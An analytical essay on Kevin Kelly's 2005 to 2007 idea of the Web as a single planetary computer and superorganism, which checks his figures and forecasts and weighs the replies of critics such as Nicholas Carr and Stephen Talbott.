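# Kevin Kelly's "One Machine": the Web as a planetary computer and superorganism, 2005 to 2007

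## What did Kelly say the Web was turning into?

The One Machine is Kevin Kelly's name for all the world's connected computers, phones and sensors, considered as a single planet-sized computer. Kelly, an American writer on technology, described it in *We Are the Web* (2005), an essay for Wired magazine in which he called it "the Machine". He returned to it in December 2007 in a talk at the EG conference, which TED published online as *The next 5,000 days of the web* (2007). Both times he argued that the Web was the first stage of this computer and that the people using the Web were already part of it.

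### Kelly, and the global brain before him

Kelly had been exploring related ideas for more than a decade. His 1994 book *Out of Control* was about systems that work with nobody in charge. He had dropped out of university after a year and spent most of the 1970s taking photographs in Asia. From 1984 to 1990 he edited the Whole Earth Review, which he calls in his *Biography* a journal of "unorthodox conceptual news". He also sat on the board of the WELL, an early online community, and was founding executive editor of Wired from 1992 to 1999.

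Kelly's stock example was the beehive. Wheeler, a pioneer of ant research, had called an insect colony a superorganism, meaning a whole that does things none of its members does alone, even though they live fairly independent lives. Kelly wrote that a bee's memory lasts six days but the hive's lasts three months. He called such leaderless collective behavior a "hive mind", and wondered what would emerge once wires connected all human beings. He gave an answer in *The Electronic Hive* (1994), an essay for Harper's. It described the Net, which then had perhaps 17 million users, as an "organism/machine", and its users as "mere neurons" in a hive mind that they could neither control nor fully perceive. Kelly had therefore worked out a good part of his 2005 argument before most people had seen a Web page.

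The broader idea that humanity and its communication networks form something like a mind is older still. Francis Heylighen, a researcher in Brussels, traced its history in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011). In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopedia whose large staff would continually index human knowledge so that anyone could consult it. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, wrote of the noosphere, a layer of thought and communication growing around the Earth in which humanity would reach a spiritual union. Peter Russell, a British physicist, coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982.

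In a later talk, *Technium Unbound* (2014), Kelly distinguished his idea from both older versions. He said Wells had been thinking mostly of the mechanical side, something close to what the Web now is, while the noosphere was about people and their collective consciousness. His own subject was "something in between", a very large machine made of humans and a lot of technology, with ties to the natural world. He proposed to describe it the way a biologist would describe an unknown organism in a petri dish.

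That contrast is reasonable for Wells and Teilhard but much weaker for researchers of Kelly's own time. Heylighen defines the global brain as the intelligent network that people form together with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links, a definition that would also fit the One Machine. Kelly mainly contributed an attitude, treating the One Machine as an object with measurable dimensions. In his 2008 post *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, he said he wanted a falsifiable claim where others had offered metaphor or mysticism.

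In 2014 Kelly was speaking of the "technium", his term for all technology, including concrete and plumbing, taken as one interacting system. The One Machine is smaller because it includes only what is on the network. Kelly does not always distinguish the two. His post *Only One Machine* is about hammers, anvils and forges, and the "one machine" of its title is the technium.

### The essay of August 2005

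Most of the Wired essay looks back over the ten years since Netscape, the browser company, first sold shares to the public. Kelly lists what forecasters, including himself and his magazine, had missed. They had expected better television, with companies somehow filling 5,000 channels, but users made the material, including the auctions on eBay, the reviews on Amazon and some 50 million blogs. In the last third of the essay, headed "2015", Kelly argues that the users who had built the Web without a plan were now building something bigger in the same way.

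Kelly wrote that the Web was becoming the operating system (the basic software on which a computer's other programs run) of a planet-wide "megacomputer". Its parts were the internet and all its services, every attached chip and device from scanners to satellites, and billions of human minds. He was extending a 1988 slogan by John Gage of Sun Microsystems, "The network is the computer", which Sun had used about stripped-down desktop machines that leave the work to the network. Kelly said the megacomputer already existed in a primitive form. He gave it a clock speed, counting a million emails a second as one megahertz, and judged it comparable in complexity to a human brain.

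Kelly accepted that if there is only one computer, the device on the desk is something less than a computer. He predicted that by 2015 desktop operating systems would hardly matter, and that a phone, a laptop and a television would all connect to the same computer. In the 1990s large companies had promised "convergence", with every kind of signal entering the home through one box that they hoped to control. Kelly instead expected many different devices, each a differently shaped window onto the same computer.

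He also expected the Machine to behave differently from a desktop computer. It would predict faults in its lines and avoid them, and remove spam and viruses with a kind of immune system. It would take over anything a person did more than twice. It would also learn, with the unusual advantage of never being switched off. Kelly pointed out that most computers are turned off constantly, while the network had run for at least ten years without stopping.

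Kelly said that everybody writes the machine's software by using it. His main example was Flickr, a photo-sharing site. If a thousand people upload pictures of bridges and each types the word "bridge" next to the picture, they create a thousand links between that word and one kind of image, without trying to teach anyone anything. People also clicked on Web pages about 100 billion times a day by Kelly's count, and he took each click as a small lesson in what people find important, which strengthens the spot where it lands. He said the growing mass of links then works as a neural net, a network of simple units that learns by strengthening some of its connections and not others. On this account, the Web changes through use, as brain cells do, without anyone separately programming it.

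This description of the Web in 2005 leaves out a step. Clicking a hyperlink does not change it, so a click can strengthen something only if a computer records the click and changes something in response. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen had noted in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996) that the Web could not learn by itself, and they worked out what one would have to add. Their system strengthens links that many users follow and weakens those that few follow. If users go from page A to B and then to C, it tries out direct links from A to C and from B back to A, and shows users only the new links that gather enough strength. They tested this on a small web of words with random links between them, and users' choices gradually sorted the words into a network of related meanings.

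Kelly's mechanism works where somebody has built the part that records. His own essay includes an example, Google, which turned the traffic and link patterns from two billion searches a month into a way of ordering the Web, though he used it to make a different point. By 2008 he was saying much the same thing, and *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* places the machine's "learning center" in the data centers of companies such as Google and Amazon. That account is less romantic but easier to defend, because the learning now happens on computers with owners. The Flickr example needs a similar correction, because tagged photographs don't learn but are material from which a program can learn to name images.

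Kelly then turned from teaching the Machine to depending on it, which he thought would surprise people most. He already found it easier to search for a fact a second or third time than to remember it. He expected that the more people taught the Machine, the more they would rely on it to know things for them. It would become their memory, and "then it will become our identity". He wrote that by 2015 many people cut off from it would not feel like themselves, as though they had undergone a lobotomy. His claim about memory extends an ordinary observation, but his claim about identity assumes, without argument, that a person's sense of self goes where their memory goes.

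Kelly ended by comparing his own time to the axial age, the period in which, as he put it, Confucius, Zoroaster, the Buddha and the later Jewish patriarchs all lived, and after which few new world religions appeared. He thought that people three thousand years from now would see the years around the Netscape share sale as another such turning point, because a planet's inhabitants wire it into one machine only once.

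### The talk of December 2007

When Kelly gave the talk, the Web was a little under 5,000 days old, and the title comes from his question about what another 5,000 days, which would run to 2021, might bring. He first described the single machine and the windows onto it, much as he had in the essay, and then drew three consequences, which the transcript at Wild Culture gives in full.

First, Kelly said, the machine would get a body. Every manufactured object would have some small connection, perhaps a radio tag, so that a shoe became "a chip with heels" and a car "a chip with wheels". Personal computers would shrink to what he called a cloudbook, with no storage of its own and a permanent wireless link, which he admitted was rather like the old idea of centralized computing. People would be part of this body too. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan had said that machines extend the human senses,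 but Kelly said that humans would become the extended senses of the machine. His example was Photosynth, a Microsoft program that combined thousands of tourists' snapshots, one from each, into a view of a famous place that existed as a whole only in the software.

The second consequence was a new structure. Kelly told the history of the network as a series of things that people had agreed to share. To link computers, their owners had to pass along one another's packets of data, and to link pages, authors had to let anyone link to theirs. The next stage would link the data inside the pages, an idea usually known as the Semantic Web. On the Web of 2007, "Pacifica", the name of the town where Kelly lives, was just a string of letters. A Semantic Web would let a program recognize it as a town with a certain latitude, longitude and population, and follow links from that fact to others. A traveler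 who had once connected to an airline's computer, and then to its page of flights, would now link to a particular seat on a flight. In Heylighen's example, a user could ask "which birds cannot fly?" and get the answer without searching through pages that might contain it. Somebody would first have to sort the world into formal categories.

Third, people would become "completely codependent" on the machine. Kelly said he no longer tried to remember things, including his own phone number. He expected listeners to find this awful and asked them to think of the alphabet, which everyone already depends on totally and without complaint. The comparison is fair for memory, but unlike a book, the machine Kelly described keeps a record of its user. Google, for example, had shown him that he searched most at eleven in the morning.

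Kelly said that "total personalization" would require "total transparency". A service can fit itself to a person only as far as it has facts about that person, so a perfect fit would require all of them. With linked data, sites would also share those facts with each other. Kelly complained that every social site made him enter his friends again. He wanted to do it once and have the information follow him around, which would mean opening his list of friends to every site he visited. He called this a much bigger step than sharing a page or a computer, and he seemed content to take it. He did not ask what the companies receiving this information should disclose in return.

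### What changed in between

Kelly's ideas changed less between the two texts than his new vocabulary suggests. In 2005 he had already described the machine's body, including billions of "ant-smart" chips in products, cars and satellites, and people's dependence on it. The talk added linked data as a program for the whole Web and said openly that people would have to give something up in return. The name "One Machine" was also new since 2005. Kelly had introduced it a month before the talk in *Dimensions of the One Machine* (2007), a post on his blog, The Technium.

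Kelly never quite settled whether the machine included its users. In the essay, he counted human minds among its components. In the blog post, he tallied computers, phones and servers, but not people. In the talk, he said "the One is us". In 2008 he defined the superorganism as the sum of all connected computing devices, but then wrote of billions of humans working within it. The distinction matters because a machine that includes people is intelligent almost by definition, since people are intelligent. Claiming that the machine is intelligent without them is far bolder, because the intelligence would have to come from somewhere else.

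Kelly's Wired essay never uses the word "conscious", but a much stronger claim appeared under his name. On 15 November 2005 the Sydney Morning Herald ran an extract from the essay as *Unto us the Machine is born* (2005), with an introduction saying that the internet as we know it would be dead by 2015, killed by a "globe-spanning artificial consciousness". An editor probably wrote the introduction, since it refers to Kelly in the third person, and the extract does not support it. Kelly begins the extract by saying that the web continues to evolve, and he never predicts the internet's death in it. He did leave room for a misreading by writing of a "new mind for an old species" and mentioning researchers, including Danny Hillis, who thought the net might be the first computer to think.

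In the talk he told the audience three times that he did not mean the machine would be conscious. He meant it would have an intelligence that anticipated what people did. He had also begun comparing it to simpler things than a brain. In July, *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (2007) had called technology as a whole a superorganism, and in December he suggested thinking of the One as a large organism on the level of a bacterium or a volvox, an aquatic green alga that forms a hollow ball of cells.

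## Does the network resemble a brain or an organism?

Kelly told his 2007 audience that the One was about the size of a human brain, then compared it to a bacterium a few minutes later. He reached the brain comparison by counting parts. His case for an organism, which he made the following year, depended on how the network behaved.

### Counting transistors and links

Kelly began his November 2007 post on The Technium by counting 2.7 billion cell phones, about half as many landlines, 1.2 billion PCs, 80 million handheld organizers and 27 million servers. He assumed roughly 100 million transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, for a PC's processor and a billion for a server's. His total was 170 quadrillion transistors. This is fine as rough arithmetic. The PCs supply 120 quadrillion and the servers 27 quadrillion, which leaves about 8 million transistors for each cell phone or organizer.

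Kelly put the number of neurons in the brain at 100 billion, so the transistors outnumber them by 1.7 million to one. Yet in the talk, according to the transcript at Wild Culture, he said that a quadrillion transistors was "almost the same as the number of neurons in your brain", which is 10,000 times too many. By June 2008 he had the ratio about right, writing in *Tap Into the 12-Million-Teraflop Handheld Megacomputer* (Kelly, 2008) of a million transistors for every neuron, but his conclusions stayed the same.

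His other comparison looks much closer. Kelly compared the Web's 55 trillion links to the brain's synapses, because a link joins two pages as a synapse joins two neurons. He thought the brain had between 100 billion and 100 trillion synapses, but that range is too wide to be much of a test, since its lower end would give each neuron only one synapse.

Nobody had counted most of Kelly's 55 trillion links. Search engines could reach about 20 billion pages with an average of 62 links each, which makes about 1.2 trillion. Kelly then added 900 billion "deep" pages, which sit behind passwords or are generated only when someone requests them, and assumed that each of these also had 62 links. These assumed links make up about 98 percent of the total. Even if all these links exist, Kelly's 100 billion clicks a day average only one click per link about every 550 days, and a brain could do little if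 its synapses were used that rarely.

Kelly used these comparisons to create a unit, the HB, for "human brain", because ordinary units were too small to be useful. He declared that the network of 2007 measured 1 HB. He did not say which quantity the HB measures, and the choice matters a good deal.

| Comparison | Network in 2007 | Brain, on Kelly's figures | Size in brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors with neurons | 170 quadrillion | 100 billion | 1.7 million |
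| All links with synapses | 55 trillion | 100 trillion (upper figure) | 0.55 |
| Links on searchable pages with synapses | 1.2 trillion | 100 trillion (upper figure) | 0.012 |

So the network was somewhere between a hundredth of a brain and nearly two million brains. In a reply that Bauwens (2008) excerpted in *Building the One Machine, call for discussion*, Nova Spivack, an entrepreneur sympathetic to the One Machine, raised the related problem that nobody knows at what level the brain computes. If much of the computation happens in the synapses, or in structures inside the neurons (a more speculative idea, which Spivack favored), counting neurons misses most of the processors.

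Kelly's "2 megahertz" has a different fault. He divided 196 billion emails a day, spam included, by the number of seconds in a day and got a little over 2 million. But a computer's clock speed is the rate of the pulse that keeps the parts of a chip in step, and the worldwide mail system has no such pulse. Kelly's figure measures the volume of traffic, so it would double if twice as many people sent mail, even if every message took just as long to arrive. The "nine exabyte RAM" on his spec sheet is odder still. RAM is a computer's working memory, but Kelly got the nine exabytes by subtracting the world's online storage from the information the world produced in a year, which leaves the data there was no room to store.

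### When would it outgrow humanity?

Kelly predicted that the machine would pass 6 billion HB, one for each person then alive, and so exceed the processing power of humanity. In his post, he dated this to between 2020 and 2040. In the talk, he said it would take 30 years, or until 2040, reasoning that the machine, unlike a brain, was doubling every two years.

Those numbers are inconsistent. Growing 6-billion-fold takes about 32.5 doublings, which at two years each would take 65 years, until 2072. Thirty years allows only 15 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 33,000, so Kelly's forecast for the end of that period was more than 180,000 times too high. Reaching 6 billion by 2020, the early end of his range, would have required a doubling about every five months.

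Kelly's date of 2040 could still hold, because he wrote that the machine's chips were doubling in both power and number. If both double every two years, the machine's total power quadruples in that time and grows more than 6-billion-fold after about 32 years, which matches his date. But the power of each chip and the number of chips would each have to grow about 77,000-fold, because 77,000 times 77,000 is about 6 billion. Starting from the billion PC chips that Kelly counted, the world would need some 77 trillion, or more than 8,000 for every person on Earth.

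The One Machine has not grown by a steady doubling every two years. Kelly seems to have offered only one later count, in the description of his 2014 talk, which mentions 4 billion mobile phones and "80 quintillion transistor chips". He must mean transistors, since that many chips would be about ten billion per person. Taken at face value, the figure is 470 times the 2007 total, far more than doubling every two years would have produced. The number of phones, however, had grown by only about half in seven years, when the same rate would have produced 30 billion. Either nearly all the growth was in transistors per device or Kelly had changed what he was counting, and the description gives no method. If the 5.3 billion devices in his original census had kept doubling, there would be about 3.8 trillion by the end of 2026, or nearly 500 per person.

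In 2008 Kelly himself put the machine's growth at close to 66 percent a year, which gives yet another date, with the machine passing 6 billion HB in the early 2050s. The date depends as much on the starting point as on the rate. With a doubling every two years, a machine that began at 1.7 million HB would overtake humanity in about 2031, and one that began at 0.012 HB would do so in about 2085. The forecast can't be precise because the HB is hardly defined.

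### The four levels

A network with as many switches as a brain need not behave like a brain, or like anything alive. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, Kelly proposed that all the world's connected computing devices form "a superorganism of computation with its own emergent behaviors". He used "emergent" to mean behavior that appears only at a higher level of organization. In *Kevin Kelly responds to Nick Carr* (2010), he gave the example of cells, which do new things as a group when they work together as an organism.

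Kelly divided the claim into four levels: a manufactured superorganism, an autonomous one, one that is also smart, and one that is conscious. He meant them both as increasingly strong definitions and as stages of growth. His hunch was that the One Machine had passed through the first two levels and was just entering the third.

He called the first level "almost trivial", and it is. Any device communicating on the internet counts as inside, and the whole uses electricity and grows. He added that efficient servers ran at 11 watts per kilogram, while the cells of living things run at between 1 and 10, and he predicted that the machine as a whole would approach the living rate. But many nonliving things also run at that rate, such as a 70-kilogram refrigerator that draws 100 watts, or about 1.4 watts per kilogram.

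Kelly's definition of a superorganism also has a gap. He explained that bees and naked mole rats can feed and move by themselves but need the colony to reproduce, so reproduction happens at the level of the superorganism. Computers do not reproduce, and for the One Machine he replaced reproduction with learning, on the grounds that the collective was smarter than any single computer. The collective may be smarter, but this change drops the trait he had used to distinguish a superorganism from a crowd of animals.

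### Traffic, heartbeats and stray packets

Kelly tried hardest to find evidence for Level II, looking for signs of a self that governs, repairs or defends itself. One of his examples was the denial-of-service attack, in which up to a million hijacked computers flood a target with requests. This is a strange choice because, as he says himself, a master computer directs the attack, so the hijacked computers are under someone's control.

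Kelly's main evidence was a change in the pattern of traffic. On the old telephone network, calls began independently, so busy and quiet moments evened out over time, and doubling the averaging period halved the variance. Internet traffic evens out much more slowly, and bursts remain visible over seconds, minutes and hours. Researchers call this self-similarity and measure it with the Hurst exponent, H, which is 0.5 when traffic has no long-term correlation and approaches 1 as bursts persist for longer. For the internet, H is usually about 0.8 or 0.9. Kelly suggested that this "phase change" might be evidence of greater autonomy, since such patterns often come from internal feedback.

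Kelly credited the observation to Reginald Smith. Kelly seems to have used the survey that Smith (2008) published as *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic*, because a sentence he quotes about feedback appears in it. In the survey, Smith favors a more ordinary explanation. Many senders share a line, and each transmits for a while and then stops. Most files are small but a few are enormous, so a few transfers last a very long time and the combined traffic has very long bursts, even if no sender reacts to any other.

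This account predicts that H should equal (3 − α)/2, where α describes how quickly large files become rare (a lower α means more very large files). Smith reports studies in which α was about 1.2, which gives an H of 0.9. The best check came later, in *Scaling in Internet Traffic* (2017). Fontugne, Abry and colleagues recorded three days of traffic on a Japanese research network and measured an α of 1.19 for transfer sizes. The formula predicts an H of 0.905, and they measured 0.9.

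Kelly also mentioned "strange attractors" and stable orbits in the traffic, which sound like signs of a self-organizing system. Smith traces them to computer simulations of TCP, the set of rules by which a sender slows down when its packets of data go missing. Evidence from real traffic did not support TCP as the cause of the long bursts. Kelly's point still has some support, since TCP may well shape traffic over short times, and Fontugne and colleagues found a separate pattern below about half a second that still had no agreed explanation. TCP does use feedback, but engineers designed it, and devices as simple as a thermostat use feedback too.

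He also wrongly described the pattern as one of very large and very small packets. Most networks cap a packet at about 1,500 bytes, so there are no very large ones. The long tail is in the sizes of the files people choose to send.

The heartbeat comparison is weaker evidence. Kelly likened the network's daily rhythms to a heartbeat and its traffic jams to heart disease. As Smith notes, the daily rhythm follows the working day, and there is also a weekly rhythm. The likeness to a heart comes from a separate study by Fukuda and two colleagues, who compared fluctuations in the number of active connections in one recording with the intervals between heartbeats. Connections at night fluctuated like the intervals of a healthy heart, and those in the congested daytime like the intervals of a diseased one. Fukuda and colleagues thought that similar mathematics might underlie both systems, but that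 would not make either system part of an organism.

Kelly had almost no evidence for level IV, consciousness, and he knew it. He cited a 2002 study of some 300 million packets in which about 5 percent of the malformed ones had no known origin, and wrote that perhaps one of these could be "an emergent signal". He didn't name the study, but the year and subject match a master's thesis, Bykova (2002), *Statistical Analysis of Malformed Packets and their Origins in the Modern Internet*. Bykova monitored two connections at Ohio University, one of them serving student dormitories, and sorted faulty packets by likely cause, from programming errors to deliberate attacks. She deliberately looked only at the headers, which work like the address on an envelope, to see how much they would reveal without the contents. Some packets were bound to remain unexplained, and "unknown" in such a study means that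 the headers weren't enough to identify the cause.

### Which predictions could have failed?

Kelly attached a prediction to each level, which most writers on the global brain had not done. For level III he expected the cloud to learn more languages, answer more questions, anticipate more actions, handle more money and become harder to turn off. It has, but anyone who expected Google and Amazon to prosper could have predicted this without believing in a superorganism. The evidence for this level has the same weakness. Kelly described a creature called "el Goog" that seeks out cheap energy, clever people and money, but companies do this for reasons their managers can explain.

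His level II prediction was better because it could have turned out false. He wrote that within ten years there should be more scale-invariant behavior, meaning patterns that look alike at every timescale, as those long bursts do. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) describes a study that reached the opposite conclusion, that the bursts would weaken as the number of connections grew.

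Neither happened, at least where anyone measured for long enough. Fontugne and colleagues also analyzed 1,176 recordings, each 15 minutes long, made on the Japanese network between 2001 and 2014. The typical H was 0.86 before the middle of 2006 and 0.94 afterward, a step that coincides with an upgrade of the line. Otherwise it stayed the same through worms, attacks and the rise of social media. This was one network in one country, so it doesn't settle the question, but it is the closest thing to a proper test of the superorganism idea, and the result went against Kelly. A rise would have been weak evidence for his idea anyway, because larger files could have caused it.

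The level IV prediction has the opposite problem, since the network may already have met half of it. Kelly said that a conscious machine would have a live map of itself, probably spread over many places, and that disturbing the map should disturb the rest. The routers that pass traffic between networks already keep something similar in their tables of routes, which they update by messaging one another. According to Smith, overloaded routers crashed during the Nimda worm of 2001, and these updates jumped from 400 a minute to 10,000. Such a surge can disrupt traffic, but nobody concluded from it that the internet was aware of itself. Kelly also required a "governing sense of 'otherness'", which might exclude the routers, but he offered no way to detect one.

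### A case that does not depend on counting

Spivack's reply to Kelly suggests that whether the network has a model of itself is a better question than how big it is. Spivack's *Towards Healthy Virtual Selves for Collective Groups* describes three stages through which collectives develop. In a crowd, such as a flock of birds, nobody is aware of the whole, though the flock may still do clever things. A group, such as an army or a company, has some structure and a chain of command. A "meta-individual" is a collective that has become an individual in its own right. This requires a model of itself and its surroundings that it can use to plan, so in this view a crowd does not become a meta-individual just by growing.

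Kelly tied the superorganism idea to biology in *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*, a post of November 2008. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had listed eight major transitions in the history of life, including those from single cells to many-celled bodies and from solitary animals to colonies. Kelly proposed a ninth, from human society to a superorganism of people and machines, and expected it to bring more cooperation, wider interdependence, richer flows of information and a new level of control. The first three were visible in 2008. The new level of control was the most important for his case, but he could name only earlier examples, such as DNA and government. People can also still have children without the internet, whereas in many of the earlier transitions, units that had once reproduced alone could afterward do so only as part of the larger whole.

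Spivack thought the global superorganism was already dimly conscious because the people in it are conscious. He suspected that consciousness is a basic property of the universe, like space or energy, and that software could not create it. He offered little support for this personal conviction, but his requirement of a self-model does not depend on it.

Heylighen (2007) had made the most careful argument a year earlier, in *The Global Superorganism*, and it does not involve transistors. He starts with a definition of life from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components, as a cell constantly rebuilds its molecules. It does not have to reproduce, since, as Heylighen remarks, nobody would deny that a childless aunt is alive, while a computer virus copies itself and is not alive.

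He argues that society passes this test because people produce other people with the help of tools and buildings, and use tools to make more tools. Only global society qualifies, since every country and company imports things it needs. Its lack of a skin does not disqualify it, because a hermit crab does not grow its own shell.

The second half of the argument is about coordination. As transport and communication become cheaper, events affect one another over longer distances, and a bad harvest in one country can put people in another out of work. Each part then needs more information about what the others are doing, which creates pressure for something like a nervous system, and the internet is becoming one. Nobody has to be in charge for this coordination to happen. Producers already respond to millions of separate wants through prices, and a hospital can leave its cleaning to an outside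 firm as long as the rooms end up clean.

This is a much stronger case than Kelly's, but if the boundary goes around all of human society, it is unsurprising that the components come from inside. Maturana and Varela also wanted to reserve their concept for biological organisms. Heylighen concedes that people remain "genetically ambivalent" about living in social systems and compete within them, which makes society more like a sponge or a slime mold, whose cells can survive alone, than like an ant nest. A bibliography from his university, *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, lists a 1995 paper which concluded that humanity could not yet be seen as a superorganism. By 2007 Heylighen was mainly asking whether it is useful to model society as if it were one.

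Heylighen's argument also supports treating society as the organism, with the internet as its nerves, rather than the One Machine as Kelly defined it in 2008. Without people, the devices would fail Heylighen's test because chips do not make chips. Kelly later moved somewhat closer to this view. In a summary of his 2014 talk, Long Now (2014) reports that he described technology as an organism living in symbiosis with people, and suggested the name "Holos" for the whole they form with the rest of life on Earth.

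## What did critics object to, and how did the forecasts turn out?

Kelly's Wired essay drew two long rebuttals within three months, and a third critic attacked the hive mind the following spring. All three doubted that being huge and useful made the Web good, though none denied that it was both. Kelly attached dates to several of his forecasts, and their outcomes now help to show who was right.

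### Rapture and free labor

Nicholas Carr, a former editor of the Harvard Business Review, published *The amorality of Web 2.0* on his blog, Rough Type, in October 2005. ("Web 2.0" was the fashionable name for sites whose users supply the material.) Carr quoted Kelly on the "spookily godlike" view from a browser and on the birth of the Machine, and called this the language of rapture. He didn't object to people seeking transcendence, but he argued that anyone who treats the Web as sacred has to assume it is a force for good, because no decent person wants to worship something amoral. In his view, people then treat participation and amateurism as good by definition and don't ask how they affect culture.

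Kelly replied in the comments that he agreed with most of this, but not with the conclusion that technology has no moral direction. He had once thought so too, and said he would need a book to explain why he had changed his mind. In a later exchange with Carr, *Is technology a moral force?*, he argued briefly that new technologies add slightly more options than they remove, and that over centuries this tiny net gain gives more people a chance to use their talents. Carr accepted that as a statistic but objected to calling it a force of love that works for every person born, because an average gain can still leave a particular child worse off. Kelly conceded that progress "may not touch each individual" and that calling it moral "may be a matter of definitions".

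This doesn't answer Carr's original question, because a gain that becomes visible only over centuries doesn't show whether the Web is doing good in a particular decade. The tests Kelly proposed for his superorganism in 2008 were a fair answer to the charge of mysticism, but they don't address Carr's question either.

Carr's practical example was Wikipedia, which Kelly had used to show how the Machine would learn. Carr reprinted passages from its entries on Bill Gates and Jane Fonda, called the first "garbage", and said he wouldn't rely on the site as a source. In the post *nicholas carr on “the amorality of web 2.0”* (2005), the Institute for the Future of the Book complained that the quotations were highly selective. Carr said they came from the first two entries he had looked up, and that an encyclopedia is best judged by its weakest entries.

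Two months later the journal Nature ran a better test. It sent experts pairs of entries on 50 scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, without telling them which was which, and got 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia's entries. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per entry. Nature concluded that Wikipedia's science entries were close to Britannica's in accuracy.

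Encyclopaedia Britannica, in *Fatally Flawed* (2006), demanded a retraction, which Nature did not give. Britannica pointed out that Wikipedia, with a third more errors, was not close to it in accuracy. It also found that one reviewer had received only the 350-word introduction to its 6,000-word article on lipids, and had then reported omissions that the rest of the article covered. Another had read a text pieced together from two articles, joined by a clause that Nature's staff had apparently written. Britannica also complained that nobody had checked the reviewers' facts, but a mistaken reviewer could hurt either encyclopedia. Cutting the articles was a more serious problem because, as far as the evidence shows, it hurt only Britannica. Wikipedia was therefore probably further behind than the totals suggest, though still much better than one would expect from Carr's two examples.

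Nature's comparison covered only science, where Wikipedia had plenty of keen graduate students to draw on and few people wanted to fight over the text. Carr had chosen entries on celebrities as his examples. He objected to the writing as much as the facts, and several of Nature's reviewers also found the Wikipedia entries they read confusing and badly structured.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) tested 700 facts drawn at random from across English Wikipedia. An AI system searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions and flagged 44 of the facts. People confirmed 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample, though the true rate could be higher because the system may have missed some. Contradictions were about three times as common in history as in mathematics, which fits the suspicion that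 Wikipedia looks more reliable when judged on its science articles, but 23 cases are too few for a reliable breakdown. Nobody ran the same check on Britannica, so the study can't settle which encyclopedia is more accurate. It also misses any mistake that Wikipedia makes consistently.

Carr's larger fear was economic. "Free trumps quality all the time", he wrote, so people who write encyclopedias for a living would "wither and die", and newspapers might follow. David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator who replied to the post, agreed that commercial encyclopedias were doomed. Microsoft closed its encyclopedia, Encarta, in 2009, and Britannica stopped printing in 2012. Carr was right about the direction, but Britannica's print sales had peaked in 1990, more than ten years before Wikipedia existed, so competition from amateurs can't explain the whole decline.

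They deserve even less of it for newspapers. American papers lost more than half their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, but mainly because advertisers left, and most of the advertising money didn't go to bloggers. Jaron Lanier, the third critic, gave a better explanation in 2006. He noted that papers were losing classified ads, while Google News was better funded than most of the reporters whose work it collected.

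In October 2025 Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, a free AI-written competitor to the volunteer-written Wikipedia, and promised that it would be far more accurate. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, found that Grokipedia's articles were often copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, and were less reliable where they differed.

### Would anyone remain a consumer?

Kelly said that "no one" would be left as a consumer once everyone was busy making things. He said a "simple extrapolation" suggested that everyone alive would soon, on average, write a song, a book and a program, make a video and keep a blog.

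This forecast was far off by his own figures. American publishers had brought out 175,000 books the year before, and at that rate it would take about 1,700 years to publish one for each American. Blogs were appearing much faster, at 14 million a year worldwide, but reaching one per person would still have taken more than 450 years. Growth would shorten both periods, but it would have to be enormous for either to happen "soon". Video is the exception, because almost everyone who owns a phone with a camera occasionally makes videos.

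Most people still mainly watch and read. For its 2005 investigation, Nature surveyed more than 1,000 scientists who had published in the journal, the kind of people Wikipedia most wanted. More than 70 percent had heard of Wikipedia, but fewer than 10 percent helped to update it. The imbalance persisted after much easier tools arrived. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that about half of American adults on TikTok had never posted a video, and that the most active quarter of these users had produced 98 percent of the group's publicly visible videos.

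Kelly also imagined everyone uploading far more than they downloaded. His model was BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each user sends out pieces of a file while receiving others. Streaming services became dominant instead, and almost all of their traffic goes to the viewer. Kelly was right that users would supply much of what other people watch, but most viewers did not become contributors.

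### Dependence and defense

Stephen Talbott, who edited a newsletter on technology and responsibility, objected that Kelly treated a technical achievement as a benefit. In *Where We Have Come To*, Talbott (2005) shared Kelly's amazement at what the Web could do, just as he was amazed by every 747 he saw. But he found nothing in Kelly's essay that would help a reader choose between Kelly's description and that of someone who recited the same list of marvels and called the result "spookily devil-like".

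He made the same point about dependence. People come to need whatever their work is organized around, and labor-saving machines had not obviously left anyone less hurried. Kelly's 2007 comparison with the alphabet comes closest to answering this. It shows that people can depend completely on something and be better off for it, but it doesn't show that this is true of the Web.

Talbott also argued that each improvement extends a machine's reach, so it can cause the same trouble somewhere more important. He called this the "fundamental deceit of technology". For example, a primitive telephone system makes callers press numbers and then connects them to a person, but better speech recognition lets a company remove the person. Talbott admitted that many systems had improved, though he said others had become horribly worse, so his argument is a useful warning but doesn't hold in every case.

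Talbott's strongest objection was about security. Kelly had forecast that by 2015 the Machine would eliminate viruses and denial-of-service attacks "the moment they are launched" and discourage the attackers from trying again. Talbott asked why the attackers wouldn't get better tools too.

In October 2016 someone used a huge collection of hijacked devices, many of them home cameras and routers, to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. Much of the American Web became hard to reach. The attack relied on cheap connected devices, which Kelly would call the Machine's body. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such floods, counted about 47 million attacks in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024. Its systems blocked them automatically, so Kelly was partly right about the defense. But particular companies sell that protection as a service, and the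 doubling suggests that it hasn't discouraged attackers.

Kelly had also called the network "the most reliable gadget we have", because it had never gone down as a whole. Talbott said this was like calling the weather reliable because it is always nice somewhere. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The internet as a whole kept running, but that did not help the travelers whose flights were grounded.

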